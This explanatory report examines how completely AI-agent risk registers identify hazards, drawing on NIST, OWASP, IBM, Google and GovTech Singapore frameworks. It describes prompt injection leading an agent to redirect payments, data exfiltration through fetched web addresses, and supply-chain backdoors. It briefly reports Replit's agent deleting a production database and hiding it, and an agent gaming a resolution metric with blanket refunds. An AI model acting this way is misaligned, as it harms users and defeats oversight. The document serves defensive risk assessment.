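# Completeness of hazard identification in risk registers for AI agents

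## What a risk register records and what "complete" can mean

A risk register is a maintained list of what could go wrong with a system. Organisations that build or run AI agents keep such registers. Each entry records how bad and how likely a problem is judged to be, what the organisation has decided to do about it, and who owns it. Filling a register starts with hazard identification, the search for sources of harm. A hazard that the search misses gets no score, owner or safeguard. A register is complete to the extent that the search found the hazards that exist. Readers cannot judge this from the register alone, because missed hazards and nonexistent ones are both absent from it.

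### Agents, tools and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that plans and acts over several steps by calling tools, which are functions such as reading a file, searching the web or sending an email. *MCP 2026 changes the rules* (Granados, 2026) describes the user of a model without tools as the model's hands, because the model lists the steps and the person opens the calendar, finds the document and sends the email.

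Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024. A program called a server offers tools, the agent's software requests a list of them, and the model picks from the list. A call is a short structured message. An example in Model Context Protocol (2026), for the version of 28 July 2026, names the tool "search" and gives it one argument, "otters". The server receives whatever argument the model chooses. Under the MCP specification, the list of tools may change over time and may depend on the requester's permissions. Servers can attach notes on how a tool behaves, but the agent's software must treat them as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts.

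Suppose a wholesaler has an agent handle mail from suppliers. The agent can read a shared mailbox, look up contracts, edit supplier records and fetch web pages, but not send email. Although a better model might make fewer mistakes when editing records, removing the agent's permission to edit them prevents those mistakes whichever model the wholesaler uses. For this reason, Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025), in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*, look for risks in an agent's model, instructions, tools and memory, and in the access controls and monitoring around it. They also consider what the whole system can do, because one tool may allow many actions. For example, a single MCP server for GitHub lets an agent both read proposed changes and commit code.

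The wholesaler's agent also reads text that strangers wrote, which exposes it to prompt injection. In this attack, someone hides instructions in content the agent reads, and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. This can happen because the model receives its user's request and the body of an email as the same kind of text, and can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from text it should only read. An attacker therefore only needs to get a page or message in front of the agent, and doesn't need access to the wholesaler's systems.

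### One row of a register

*Integrating Cybersecurity and Enterprise Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a template for cybersecurity risk registers. The invented entry below uses that template for the wholesaler's agent.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ID | 7 |
| Priority | 1 |
| Risk description | An email with hidden instructions leads the agent to replace a supplier's bank details, and the firm pays a fraudster |
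| Risk category | Payment fraud |
| Likelihood | 0.5 |
| Impact | 0.6 |
| Exposure rating | 30% (moderate) |
| Response type | Mitigate |
| Response cost | $15,000 a year |
| Response description | A clerk phones the supplier before new bank details take effect |
| Risk owner | Head of purchasing |
| Status | Open |

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard vocabulary, in which a hazard is a source of potential harm and a control is a measure that maintains or modifies risk. The hazard in this row is a state of the system in which an agent that reads mail from strangers can also change where the firm's money goes. The harm is the lost payment, and the control is the phone call. Safety standards express risk as the probability and severity of harm. Residual risk is the risk that remains after the response, which here includes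 the chance that the clerk may ring a number that came from the same email.

*On The Quantitative Definition of Risk* (Kaplan and Garrick, 1981) illustrates the difference between a hazard and a risk with an ocean crossing. The ocean is the same hazard for any boat, but crossing it is a great risk in a rowboat and a small one in a liner. The paper counts simple awareness as a safeguard, because a driver who knows about a hole around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. This is a reason to record hazards even when nobody can yet do much about them.

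Documents differ in how they use "risk" and "hazard". In NIST's guidance, "risk" covers good outcomes as well as bad, and one row of its sample register is an opportunity. Khoo and colleagues use "hazard" for the resulting impact, such as a data breach, which other authors would call a consequence or a harm. Anyone who compares two registers has to check what the rows in each one describe.

### Four ways a hazard escapes treatment

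A hazard may be missing from a register because nobody thought of it. This is a silent omission, since there is no record that anyone considered the hazard. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) separates dangers that nobody yet understands from "unknown knowns", which people understand in theory or know implicitly but which the assessment overlooked. For example, a purchasing clerk may know exactly how invoice fraud works, and talking to the clerk would have put it on the register, but interviews can't identify a failure that nobody has encountered.

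An assessor working down a template may mark an entry "not applicable". Keeping the row in the register, with the reason, lets later readers challenge the decision. If the assessor deletes the row to tidy the document, people who weren't involved can't tell from the register that the hazard was considered.

Other hazards score below a relevance threshold, the minimum score that some organisations set for a listed risk to need explicit treatment. A risk with a low score can still stay in the register. NIST's sample register includes a PC stolen from the reception area, with a likelihood of 0.75, an impact of 0.1 and an exposure of 7.5%. The response is "accept" and the cost is zero, yet the row has a named owner and an open status. The exposure figure can mislead, however, because a disaster with a likelihood of 0.075 and an impact of 1 would also come out at 7.5%. Kaplan and Garrick object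 to multiplying probability by consequence because it equates two such cases.

Finally, an organisation can declare a whole area out of scope, such as the supplier's own systems or anything that happens after the agent hands over to a person. The register then records the boundary but usually not the hazards beyond it. Ziosi and colleagues note that there is no standard way to list a system's dependencies when setting its scope, which creates blind spots where one company's product connects to another's. Wisakanto and colleagues describe a similar problem in safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a given use. Assessors may be tempted to keep the argument manageable by choosing a narrower context than the one in which the system will run, which leaves out some risks.

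Guidance differs on where to record scope. NIST uses context to inform the register but does not include it there, and assumptions can go into a separate risk detail record, which keeps the register short. Ziosi and colleagues want the register itself to document its scope and assumptions, the methods of identification and the changes between versions. Their approach seems better for agents, because tools and permissions change often and someone reading only the short register cannot tell which version of the agent it describes. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) reports that most developers of the largest models do not explain why they prioritised or excluded particular risks, so practice falls short of both approaches.

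### The agent with no upload tool

Suppose the wholesaler's register contains this line: "Data leakage: not applicable, the agent has no upload tool." The entry looks sound because the agent cannot send email or attach a file, and its web tool only fetches pages.

Fetching a page sends its address to the website, and websites commonly log the addresses that visitors request. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains how an attacker can use this. Hidden instructions lead the agent to request an address containing private information, which the attacker then reads in the site's log. The user may notice nothing, because the request can happen in the background and the agent may never mention it in the conversation. Willison (2026) describes a demonstration against Anthropic's Claude that extracted a user's name, home city and employer through the addresses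 that a fetching tool visited. Anthropic then stopped the tool from following links it found inside fetched pages.

The assessor had inferred from a tool's name that the agent could not send data out. Every tool call sends data out, including the search for otters, and the MCP specification recommends showing users the inputs to a tool before the call is made, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration". Limiting the agent to well-known sites helps but does not fully fix the entry, because many legitimate sites forward visitors elsewhere, so a request can start at a trusted address and end at the attacker's. OpenAI's safeguard lets an agent load an address automatically only if an independent web crawler, with no access to user data, has already found that exact address in public. For any other address, the system steers the agent to a different site or shows the user a warning.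 OpenAI's guarantee covers only quiet leaks through the address itself, not misleading or harmful content on the page.

A more reliable entry would include what it depends on, for example: "Leakage by file transfer: not applicable while the tool list of 1 March stands. Leakage through web addresses: see row 12." The first sentence goes out of date when someone adds a tool, and a reviewer can see that it has.

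### Absolute and relative completeness

An absolutely complete register would contain every hazard the agent has. The objection that no such list exists is older than language models. Kaplan and Garrick define risk as the answer to three questions: what can happen, how likely it is, and what follows if it does. Written as a set, the risk is

R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

where sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. Critics of a large American study of nuclear reactor safety had replied, in effect, that the true list is infinite and any analysis stops at some N, so the scenarios to worry about are the ones nobody listed.

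Kaplan and Garrick accept that the list is incomplete but reject the conclusion that the reactors should not go ahead, because an analysis of whatever replaces them would be just as incomplete. They then make the list logically complete by adding one more category, sₙ₊₁, defined as everything not otherwise on the list. They admit that this looks like a trick, but it lets them use evidence to assess how probable the "other" category is. One piece of evidence is always available, which is that nothing in that category has happened yet.

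A run of uneventful tasks is weaker evidence of completeness for an agent than it looks. A common rule of thumb says that after 3,000 such tasks, the rate of surprises is probably below about one in a thousand. This assumes that future tasks resemble past ones, but an agent's tools may change overnight and an attacker may choose what it reads. Testers also can't try every possibility, since 20 tools allow 3.2 million different sequences of five calls, even before anyone varies the arguments. Testing finds some hazards but cannot certify that none remain. As Wisakanto and colleagues point out, a failed attempt to bring out a capability does not prove that the system lacks it. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, faces the same difficulty. It treats "completeness uncertainty" separately from doubts about a model or its numbers, and its guidance includes monitoring, feedback and corrective action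 as ways to deal with it.

Relative completeness is how fully a register covers a stated reference. It is a weaker claim than absolute completeness, but an outsider can check it. Three references are in common use.

A public list of threats is the easiest standard of completeness to apply. The wholesaler takes a published list, notes its version, and shows a row or a reasoned exclusion for every entry. This works well for catching hazards that other people already know about. It would not have caught the bad entry about data leakage, because that entry has a row and a reason. Ziosi and colleagues also relay a warning that such lists can give a misleading sense of completeness when they are not backed by empirical data.

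Modelling the system takes more work. Someone draws the agent with its tools, data stores and users, and asks at each point what could go wrong. One established method, the hazard and operability study (HAZOP), applies guidewords such as "no", "more" and "less" to each part of a process. Applying "more" to web fetching raises the question of whether a request could carry more than a page's address, which would probably have overturned the exclusion. But the analysis covers only what is in the drawing, and Ziosi and colleagues observe that general-purpose AI strains methods developed for bounded, predictable systems.

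The third reference is past incidents, and the test is how many known failures of similar agents would have matched a row in the register. The case Willison describes would have exposed the wholesaler's mistake at once. However, incident databases rely heavily on voluntary reports and tend to collect incidents that drew public attention, which may not be the most frequent or the most serious. They also omit failures that haven't happened yet. Khoo and colleagues suggest keeping only risks that research or industry cases support, which keeps speculation out of a register but limits it to what has already been documented.

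The case for studying omissions assumes that nobody can establish absolute completeness for an agent that reads open-ended content and calls changeable tools, so a claim of completeness is worth only as much as its stated reference and written exclusions. This assumption is false for some systems. For example, an agent with two read-only tools, a fixed set of documents and no network connection may have few enough possible states for someone to check them all. For agents in ordinary use, a proof covering every present and future input and tool would refute the assumption, but Wisakanto and colleagues say that no current method gives complete safety guarantees.

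A track record could also count against this view. Several organisations could freeze their agents' registers at launch while independent investigators logged every incident over the following years, including after tool changes. If every incident matched a row specific enough to describe the path to harm, the gap between relative and absolute completeness would have little practical importance. The claim about exclusions needs a separate test. If registers with reasoned exclusions missed as many incidents as registers without them, recording the reasons would have little practical value.

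## The OWASP list for agentic applications and other public threat lists

A team that builds a register from a public list first notes the edition, because names and numbering change. It then asks what each entry would mean for its own agent. The team either turns the entry into one or more rows about its own tools and data, or excludes it and records why. It then adds scores, responses and owners. *AI Risk Atlas* (Bagehorn, Brimijoin and colleagues, 2025) describes companies using IBM's list of AI risks in roughly this way. A company plans a response to each risk it judges relevant. IBM makes it optional to document the rest to show how the company manages risk, although some standards require an answer to every item. Public lists range from two risks to more than 1,700. GovTech Singapore publishes a whole baseline register.

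### The OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications

OWASP is an open community that publishes free guidance on software security. Its GenAI Security Project released the 2026 edition of the Top 10 for Agentic Applications at a London summit in December 2025, and that edition was still current in early December 2026. The page for *Securing Agentic Applications V2*, a newer OWASP companion guide, advertises the next London summit for 9 December 2026, so a team starting a register now should check for a newer edition of the Top 10.

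OWASP (2025) credits the list to more than 100 researchers, practitioners, user organisations and technology companies, who worked on it for over a year. A review board with members from NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute evaluated it. Security vendors took part, and one of the list's leaders, Keren Katz, works for the security company Tenable. Vendors see many attacks, but they also gain when customers worry about attacks.

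The list is based on expert judgement and incidents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) names an incident for six of the ten entries. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) gives scenarios for the other four.

| Entry | What it covers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text in an email, document or page redirects the agent | Incident: in EchoLeak, an email caused Copilot to leak data without a click |
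| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses permitted tools in harmful ways | Incident: destructive output from Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent inherits or passes on too much authority | Scenario: a powerful GitHub credential leaks to a less trusted agent |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | The agent loads poisoned or fake tools, servers or models | Incident: the GitHub MCP exploit |
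| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code | Incident: AutoGPT ran an attacker's commands from a web page |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | Planted content steers later tasks | Incident: an attack on Gemini's long-term memory |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Attackers forge, alter or replay messages between agents | Scenario: a fake agent joins under a copied description |
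| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault spreads through linked agents | Scenario: a false alarm triggers automatic network shutdowns |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | People approve harmful actions because they trust the agent | Scenario: a finance operator approves a fraudulent supplier payment |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A misaligned or compromised agent departs from its purpose | Incident: Replit's agent deleted a production database and hid it |

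Sotiropoulos uses both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack" for ASI01, so a register should cite the list's edition and the entry's number as well as its name.

Sotiropoulos and colleagues write that none of the ten risks is theoretical, but the incidents they name support this for only six. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), OWASP's 2026 status report on agent security ties known vulnerabilities, vendor advisories and breaches to nearly every category, whereas the 2025 report catalogued plausible threats.

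OWASP used a more explicit method for its sister list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications. According to Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026), practitioners' votes determined 75% of the weighting, and data from 6,639 incidents influenced the other 25%. Voters had put Misinformation near the bottom, but the data moved it up two places. Prompt injection stayed first despite few recorded incidents. OWASP attributes the low count to a "defense effect", in which teams block the attack so often that few successes reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would also be low if the attack were rare. For agents, however, Help Net Security's account of the status report links prompt injection to most of the incidents. The announcements of the agentic list mention no voting formula, so readers cannot tell how much the incidents influenced the choice of entries.

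### Applying the ten entries

For the wholesaler's mail agent, ASI01 leads to the row about payment fraud through hidden instructions in an email. ASI09 improves that row. In OWASP's scenario, the finance operator pays because the agent reports that the payment met policy requirements, so the wholesaler should check whether its clerk takes the supplier's phone number from the agent's summary. The team can exclude ASI07 while it runs a single agent, and ASI05 while the agent cannot run code. ASI06 depends on whether the agent keeps notes between tasks, which the team may have to find out.

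None of the ten entries is headed "data leakage". OWASP sorts mainly by how things go wrong, and leaks appear as a consequence of goal hijack or tool misuse. A team could therefore answer all ten entries and still leave data leakage wrongly marked "not applicable, the agent has no upload tool".

The agentic list is a top ten, so it leaves out many known risks by design. OWASP (2025) calls it a "clear starting point". A separate crosswalk in OWASP's *Resources Library* links 51 vulnerabilities from four lists to outside frameworks. The agentic list also covers only security, so it has no entry for treating suppliers unfairly. It has no separate entry for running up a huge bill either, though the LLM list covers this as Unbounded Consumption.

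Ordinary mistakes fit the agentic list's ten entries poorly. Suppose an agent misreads a genuine invoice and edits the wrong supplier's record. There is no attacker or second agent, and the agent's goal has not changed. The closest entry is tool misuse, which Sotiropoulos describes mainly as a result of manipulation. OWASP's LLM list covers this case because its Misinformation entry includes wrong output that drives tool calls. But OWASP's project leads direct teams to the agentic list once a model has tools and memory, and a team that reads only that list may miss the Misinformation entry.

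### Shorter and longer lists

Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment*, part of the company's Secure AI Framework (SAIF), reports on two agent risks. "Rogue actions" are operations that do not match the user's intent, whether because of an error or an attack. "Sensitive data disclosure" means revealing private information to people who should not have it. The user answers seven questions about permissions, logs, human oversight, the model's own safeguards, limits on tools, screening of inputs and outputs, and testing. The report sorts these controls into those in place and those that need consideration.

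None of the seven questions covers which tools the agent has or whose text it reads, so the wholesaler could answer yes to all of them and learn nothing about leaks through web addresses. But a team is unlikely to overlook data disclosure when it is one of only two headings. Google offers the assessment as a way to start conversations, and it is better suited to that than to filling a register.

IBM's AI Risk Atlas is much broader than the OWASP list. The counts in Bagehorn and colleagues add up to 95 risks, 22 of them specific to agents. Of those 22, six concern governance, four concern robustness and four concern effects on society. Others concern fairness, privacy, explainability and wasted computing. A team that used both lists would find attacks to include in its register in OWASP's list and many of the other harms in IBM's.

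The MIT AI Risk Repository is larger still, with more than 1,700 risks from 74 existing frameworks, according to *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026). The repository classifies risks by cause (human or AI, intentional or not, before or after deployment) and by seven areas of impact. Because it keeps its sources' vocabulary, equivalent risks appear as separate entries. It also mixes ways harm arises, such as "dataset bias", with harms themselves, such as "discriminatory outcomes". Galdon Clavell and colleagues consider it too long for planning an audit. It seems more useful once a team has a draft register and wants to check whether a whole type of harm is missing.

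Registers built from different lists are hard to compare, even when the lists use similar terms. Google's "rogue actions" include those an agent takes when it follows instructions in a malicious email. OWASP classifies that case under ASI01 and uses "rogue agents" for agents that have themselves become misaligned or compromised.

### How far existing frameworks cover agents

In July 2026, Galdon Clavell and colleagues at Eticas, a company that audits AI systems, published a mapping of their risk taxonomy onto 18 outside frameworks, including laws, standards and research lists. The taxonomy has 70 subcategories in 10 categories. Eticas's auditors did the mapping by hand, category by category, and graded each match as exact, close, broad, narrow or related. The published summary covers eight categories and shows the best match between any subcategory in each category and each framework.

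The summary shows an exact or close match for the Agentic AI category in five frameworks: OWASP's agentic list, an agent profile from the Cloud Security Alliance, the certification standard AIUC-1, IBM's atlas, and AIR 2024, a taxonomy drawn from government rules and company policies. It shows a weaker match in two, the EU AI Act and NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, and no match in eleven others, including ISO/IEC 42001 and the MIT repository. The discussion leaves AIR 2024 out of the group with direct coverage and dates the whole group to 2025 or later, so it conflicts with the summary on that framework.

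The paper calls the thin coverage a structural gap. Laws and standards take years to negotiate, whereas agents came into use in about eighteen months. The paper concludes that an audit of an agent against the EU AI Act or ISO/IEC 42001 will be incomplete, and that auditors should add one of the frameworks written for agents.

That advice is sensible, but the counts are rough. A framework gets the top mark if it closely matches a single agentic subcategory, so a framework marked "close" may still have large gaps. A blank means only that the auditors recorded no match, and some of MIT's 1,700 entries may still concern agents. Environmental impact is covered even more thinly than agents, with exact or close matches in four frameworks rather than five, while bias and fairness has them in twelve. The auditors treat their mappings as tentative, and their description of OWASP's list includes "insufficient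 observability", which is not one of its ten entries. They also disclose that Eticas sells audits, so it benefits if existing frameworks look inadequate.

Eticas's second test is useful for anyone with a risk register. Eticas looked for each of NIST's twelve risk areas for generative AI in its own taxonomy. Mapping in the other direction, from its own categories to other frameworks, cannot reveal a category that Eticas lacks, because a missing category never appears as a row. Seven of the NIST areas had direct coverage and four had partial coverage. Intellectual property was missing, and Eticas recorded it as a gap instead of claiming a weak match. It treats missing tests in the same way. Its entry on leaks of personal data lists contamination between customers as one route to harm and leaves the test slot empty, so readers can see that a test is still needed.

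### IBM's questions for choosing relevant risks

An organisation working from a list of 95 risks needs a way to decide which ones apply. *Developing a Risk Identification Framework for Foundation Model Uses* (Piorkowski, Richards and colleagues, 2025) proposes questionnaires that start from how the organisation will use a model, because the same false statement may matter in a contract summary but not in a creative writing exercise.

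The researchers took five risks from IBM's atlas: hallucination, toxic output, prompt injection, restrictions on a model's use, and personal information in data. They asked a panel of five AI risk researchers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, under what conditions each risk deserves attention. The panel gave fourteen conditions, between one and five per risk, which the researchers turned into questions. People answer these in three questionnaires, one when the organisation defines the use, one when it acquires the model, and one when it combines the two. A product owner can answer the first, but the other two need a data scientist.

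The published example covers three of the five risks. Of the eight questions in the first questionnaire, A1 to A5 collect background, such as the problem to be solved and the expected users, and A6 to A8 help decide whether toxic output or prompt injection is a potential risk. If the answers meet one of the panel's conditions, the method flags the risk, and reviewers then judge whether it matters. If the answers meet none, the risk never reaches the reviewers' list. Reviewers can therefore dismiss a risk that was flagged by mistake, but they would struggle to catch one that the method missed.

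The paper treats missing information more cautiously. If a model's documentation includes nothing on whether anyone screened the training data for toxic content, the paper would flag toxic output, because there is no evidence against it, and leave the final decision to the organisation. This caution does not apply when someone misunderstands the question and confidently answers "no".

The paper demonstrates the method on one imagined system, a question-answering assistant in a tourist visitor centre. The method flags prompt injection because visitors can type to the assistant and see its replies, and some may be malicious. The example shows that the steps work together, but the paper reports no trial in which teams used the questionnaires and no count of real hazards that the questions missed, so it gives no error rate. Its stated aim was to explore what such a framework needs.

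### An answer that removes a real hazard

Suppose the wholesaler's purchasing manager fills in the first questionnaire for the mail agent.

| Question, shortened | Manager's answer |
|---|---|
| A6. Will the input include content that people created? | Yes, suppliers' emails |
| A7. Could users include malicious people outside the company? | No, only purchasing staff use the agent |
| A8. Could those malicious users send inputs and see the output? | No, there are none |

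The panel's condition for prompt injection begins "If a malicious user can prompt the model". According to these answers, there is no such user, so the risk is excluded and the fraud row is never added to the register. But a fraudster can still email the shared mailbox with hidden instructions to replace a supplier's bank details.

The manager answered in good faith, because a note beside A2 defines expected users as the people who use the model's output, which excludes the fraudster. In the visitor centre the attacker and the user are the same person, but an agent also reads text from people who never use it. Answering "yes" to A7 might not keep the row either, because A8 is about whether the attacker can see the output, and the fraudster doesn't need to see it to receive the money.

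Another of the panel's conditions nearly covers the problem. It is that content created by people may include instructions that cause the model to generate falsehoods. The manager's "yes" to A6 would help meet this condition, but the condition is listed under hallucination. A reviewer would receive a flag for false statements and would have to work out that the same instructions could lead to a change in a bank account.

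A better question for an agent would be whether anyone outside the company can put text where the agent will read it. The register should also keep the unflagged risk, along with the answers that removed it. This is still necessary with IBM's newer tools. Bagehorn and colleagues describe software in which a language model picks the most relevant risks for a given use. If the description of that use mentions only the purchasing staff, the model may make the same mistake as the manager. Bagehorn and colleagues still consider human oversight and manual checks essential.

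### The case for and against lists

The strongest reason to use a list is that few teams know every risk. Piorkowski and colleagues think any one member of an organisation is unlikely to know the details of each AI risk and how to deal with it. A list lets such a team draw on other people's experience with little effort. The purchasing manager who answered "no" to A7 would have seen the hazard again in ASI01, because Sotiropoulos lists emails as one of the places where attackers hide new goals.

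Lists also make registers easier to compare. If two suppliers number their rows by OWASP's entries, a customer can compare their answers to ASI04 and ask why only one excluded it. The comparison shows which suppliers considered a topic, but not how well. As evidence of the list's influence, Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft, NVIDIA and Amazon Web Services refer to OWASP's earlier guidance on agents. This is evidence that the guidance has been adopted, but it doesn't show whether teams that use it miss fewer hazards.

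Critics worry that a list anchors its users. A team with ten headings may look for examples of those ten and stop when each has a row. It could then miss a hazard like the misread invoice. The concern is plausible, but neither the OWASP announcements nor the IBM papers test it. A trial could give some teams the list at the start and others only after they had written their own draft, then compare both sets of registers with later incidents. Until someone runs such a trial, writing a draft before reading the list is an easy precaution.

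Lists also lag behind the tools. Help Net Security reports that seven of the 53 agent projects OWASP tracks release updates at least daily, and that one averaged a release every eight hours. At that rate, the project would put out nearly 1,100 versions between two yearly editions of a list.

The list's headings are less likely to go out of date than a team's checks against them. In March 2026, attackers placed a backdoor in LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to reach language models, and people downloaded it nearly 47,000 times in three hours. The attack came after OWASP published its list, yet it fits ASI04 as written. A team's check against ASI04, however, can become outdated with a single software update. The makers of postmark-mcp, a malicious MCP server, released fifteen clean versions before they added one line that sent data out. If a team had inspected any of the clean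 versions and excluded the hazard, that update would have made the exclusion wrong.

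## GovTech Singapore's register and its relevance threshold

A team that starts from a public list of risks still has to decide which entries matter for its own agent. GovTech Singapore, the government's technology agency, publishes a method for this called the Agentic Risk and Capability (ARC) Framework, which includes a ready-made register and a numerical rule for setting risks aside. According to the *Agentic Risk & Capability Framework*, GovTech's Responsible AI team developed it with feedback from Singapore's digital ministry and its cybersecurity agency.

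Khoo and colleagues wrote their framework for central teams that oversee many agents at once. They think in-depth assessments of every agent are possible as an interim measure but unsustainable. Under the framework, developers instead start from a shared list and narrow it for each agent.

### How a risk qualifies for the register

A risk must originate from an element of the system, involve a failure mode and result in at least one listed hazard, which here means a harmful impact.

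The framework has 20 elements. Four are components of a single agent: its model, instructions, tools and memory. Three concern the design of the whole system: how its agents connect, what each may access, and how people monitor them. The other 13 are capabilities, or actions the system can take by itself, such as searching the internet, making payments or running code.

GovTech Singapore's *Risks of agentic systems* gives examples of the three failure modes. Agent failure occurs when the agent performs badly or pursues the wrong goal, as when a customer service agent refunds every complaint to raise its resolution rate. External manipulation occurs when an attacker tricks the agent, for example through prompt injection. Tool or resource malfunction occurs when something the agent relies on breaks, is inadequate or falls under an attacker's control. A slow customer database, for example, may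 cause a batch of transactions to fail.

Hazards fall into nine categories. Four concern security and cover data, applications, networks and access rights. Five concern safety and cover illegal activities, discriminatory content, inappropriate content, danger to users, and misrepresentation.

The wholesaler's payment fraud qualifies because it originates from the agent's capability to manage files and data, involves external manipulation and results in an illegal activity. It fits the register's row on prompt injection through malicious files or data.

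The register's 20 elements, three failure modes and nine hazards give 540 possible combinations, but it has 46 rows. One row can cover many combinations, as the row on prompt injection through websites covers every hazard, and some combinations make no sense, such as a tool malfunction in the agent's instructions, so the difference is not a count of gaps. However, the register does not record which combinations its makers considered and rejected.

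### Why the framework uses capabilities

Khoo and colleagues prefer capabilities to individual tools mainly because tools are too numerous and change too fast. For example, several search services do the same job. Separate controls for each tool would soon become obsolete and inconsistent. Focusing on capabilities also lets a central team scrutinise powerful agents more closely, and people without technical training can understand a risk that comes from an action.

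This approach would have helped the wholesaler, whose register wrongly excluded data leakage because the agent had no upload tool. Since the agent can read contracts, the ARC register would include a row on exposing sensitive data from files or databases. The assessor would then have to score the risk and could not dismiss it based on a tool's name.

The assessor might still give it a low score. The register has only two rows under internet access, one for malicious websites and one for unreliable information. Both concern what the agent reads, so neither leads an assessor to consider what information a page request might send outside the company. Grouping tools by capability also hides differences between them. A tool that fetches any address and one that fetches only addresses already known to be public both count as internet access.

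### The Researcher and the Vibe Coder

The paper uses two imaginary agents as examples. One of them, the Researcher, takes a question, clarifies its scope, plans the work, searches the web and writes a report. Khoo and colleagues identify planning, natural language communication and internet access as its three capabilities. They count 38 applicable risks from these capabilities and from the agent's components and design.

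They then score each risk from 1 to 5 for impact and for likelihood. The Researcher's company has set a relevance threshold of 3 for impact and 4 for likelihood, and only risks that reach both need explicit treatment. Prompt injection through malicious websites meets both thresholds. It scores 4 for impact because the effects could extend beyond the system, and 5 for likelihood because real cases exist and an attacker needs no access to the system. By the paper's count, ten risks remain, with 17 associated controls for the team to adopt or adapt.

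The Vibe Coder builds simple web apps for people who can't program and deploys them to a staging environment, where users test them before release. It has seven capabilities, including running code and managing systems. By the paper's count, 48 risks apply to it, of which 25 score at least 3 for both impact and likelihood. One of these 25 is the deletion of database tables or files. It scores 3 for impact because the apps are not yet in real use, and 4 for likelihood because Replit's coding agent has already done this.

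Khoo and colleagues attribute the Vibe Coder's longer list partly to its having more risks and partly to its company's lower threshold. The deletion example doesn't show the effect of the lower threshold, because a risk scored 3 and 4 would also have passed the Researcher's threshold.

### Reconciling the counts

The paper's totals do not match its own register. It counts 48 applicable risks for an agent, but its appendices list only 46 risks, along with 88 controls. GovTech Singapore's *Interactive Risk Register* also listed 46 risks and 88 controls in February 2026. Selecting the rows for each agent's components, design and capabilities gives 28 risks for the Researcher and 37 for the Vibe Coder.

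The paper's full assessment of the Researcher marks nine risks as relevant, only three of which are on the paper's list of ten. Of the other seven on that list, three come from capabilities the Researcher lacks, two have numbers (053 and 054) that don't exist in the register, and the assessment drops the remaining two.

The most likely explanation is that Khoo and colleagues wrote the examples using an earlier, longer register and then revised the register. GovTech's website still has a third example with different wording for many risks. In the 2026 conference version of the paper, Khoo and colleagues repeat the old totals, leave out the appendices and refer readers to the online register.

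The mismatch has also hidden an omission. The assessment has 28 rows, as expected, but it has two scores for missing decision records and none for feedback loops and runaway behaviour. This second risk applies to the Researcher because it has several agents that pass work to each other. The risk might well have fallen below the threshold, but nobody recorded a score or a reason. Checking each risk's number, rather than just the row count, would have revealed the gap.

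### Reasons for dropping risks

The full assessment gives a reason for every score, so readers can check the decisions. These are some of the risks it drops.

| Risk | Impact | Likelihood | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted or compromised model | 3 | 1 | The models come from trusted providers |
| Untrusted input in system instructions | 2 | 1 | Delimiters separate users' text from the system's instructions |
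| Poisoned memory | 3 | 1 | Only the system's owner can update the memory, and users should check outputs |
| Late detection of failures | 2 | 2 | The effects stay largely within the system, and users can give feedback |
| Repeating personal information | 2 | 3 | The agent finds only what is already on the public internet |
| Reproducing copyrighted content | 3 | 2 | Nobody has demonstrated this for agents that summarise several pages |

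Some of these reasons describe safeguards. The register's controls for a compromised model include using only trusted developers, and its controls for untrusted input include delimiters. Both are Level 0 controls, which the framework treats as mandatory. The assessment rates the risks as unlikely because these controls are in place, then drops both the risks and their controls. If a developer later switches to a cheaper model from an unknown source, the remaining rows don't require anyone to object.

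It would be better to score the risk without its safeguards, or to keep it in the register with a note that its low score depends on them. GovTech recommends that teams adopt each technical control or explain why they haven't, but a team would normally do this only for controls on risks that passed the threshold.

The assessment is also inconsistent about whether users check the Researcher's outputs. It gives poorly aligned behaviour an impact of 2 because a person views and verifies the outputs, but unqualified advice an impact of 4 because users are likely to trust them. Correcting this would not change which risks pass the threshold, because poorly aligned behaviour also has a likelihood of 1. For another agent, the same inconsistency could determine whether a risk is treated.

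### What the threshold removes

The rule sets two separate minimums. A risk with impact *I* and likelihood *L* is relevant if

*I* ≥ *a* and *L* ≥ *b*

where the organisation chooses *a* and *b* according to how much risk it will accept. With the Researcher's minimums of 3 and 4, a risk scored 5 for impact and 3 for likelihood is dropped, although its product is 15. A risk scored 3 and 4 stays, although its product is only 12. The Researcher's assessment contains a risk with scores of 3 and 4, the production of controversial content. It has no risk with an impact of 5, so the dropped case is hypothetical.

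The scales in GovTech Singapore's *For Governance Teams* show how serious such a case could be. An impact of 5 means a loss of more than $1 million, major irreversible harm to people, severe regulatory violations or criminal liability. An impact of 3 means a loss of $10,000 to $100,000 or minor, reversible harm. A likelihood of 3 means the event may occur under certain circumstances, and 4 means it is likely.

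These likelihood scores have no probabilities attached. If 3 meant a 10% chance each year and 4 meant a 50% chance, the dropped risk would have an expected loss of more than $100,000 a year, compared with $5,000 to $50,000 for the one that stays. Requiring the two scores to multiply to at least 12 would keep both risks but drop one scored 5 and 2.

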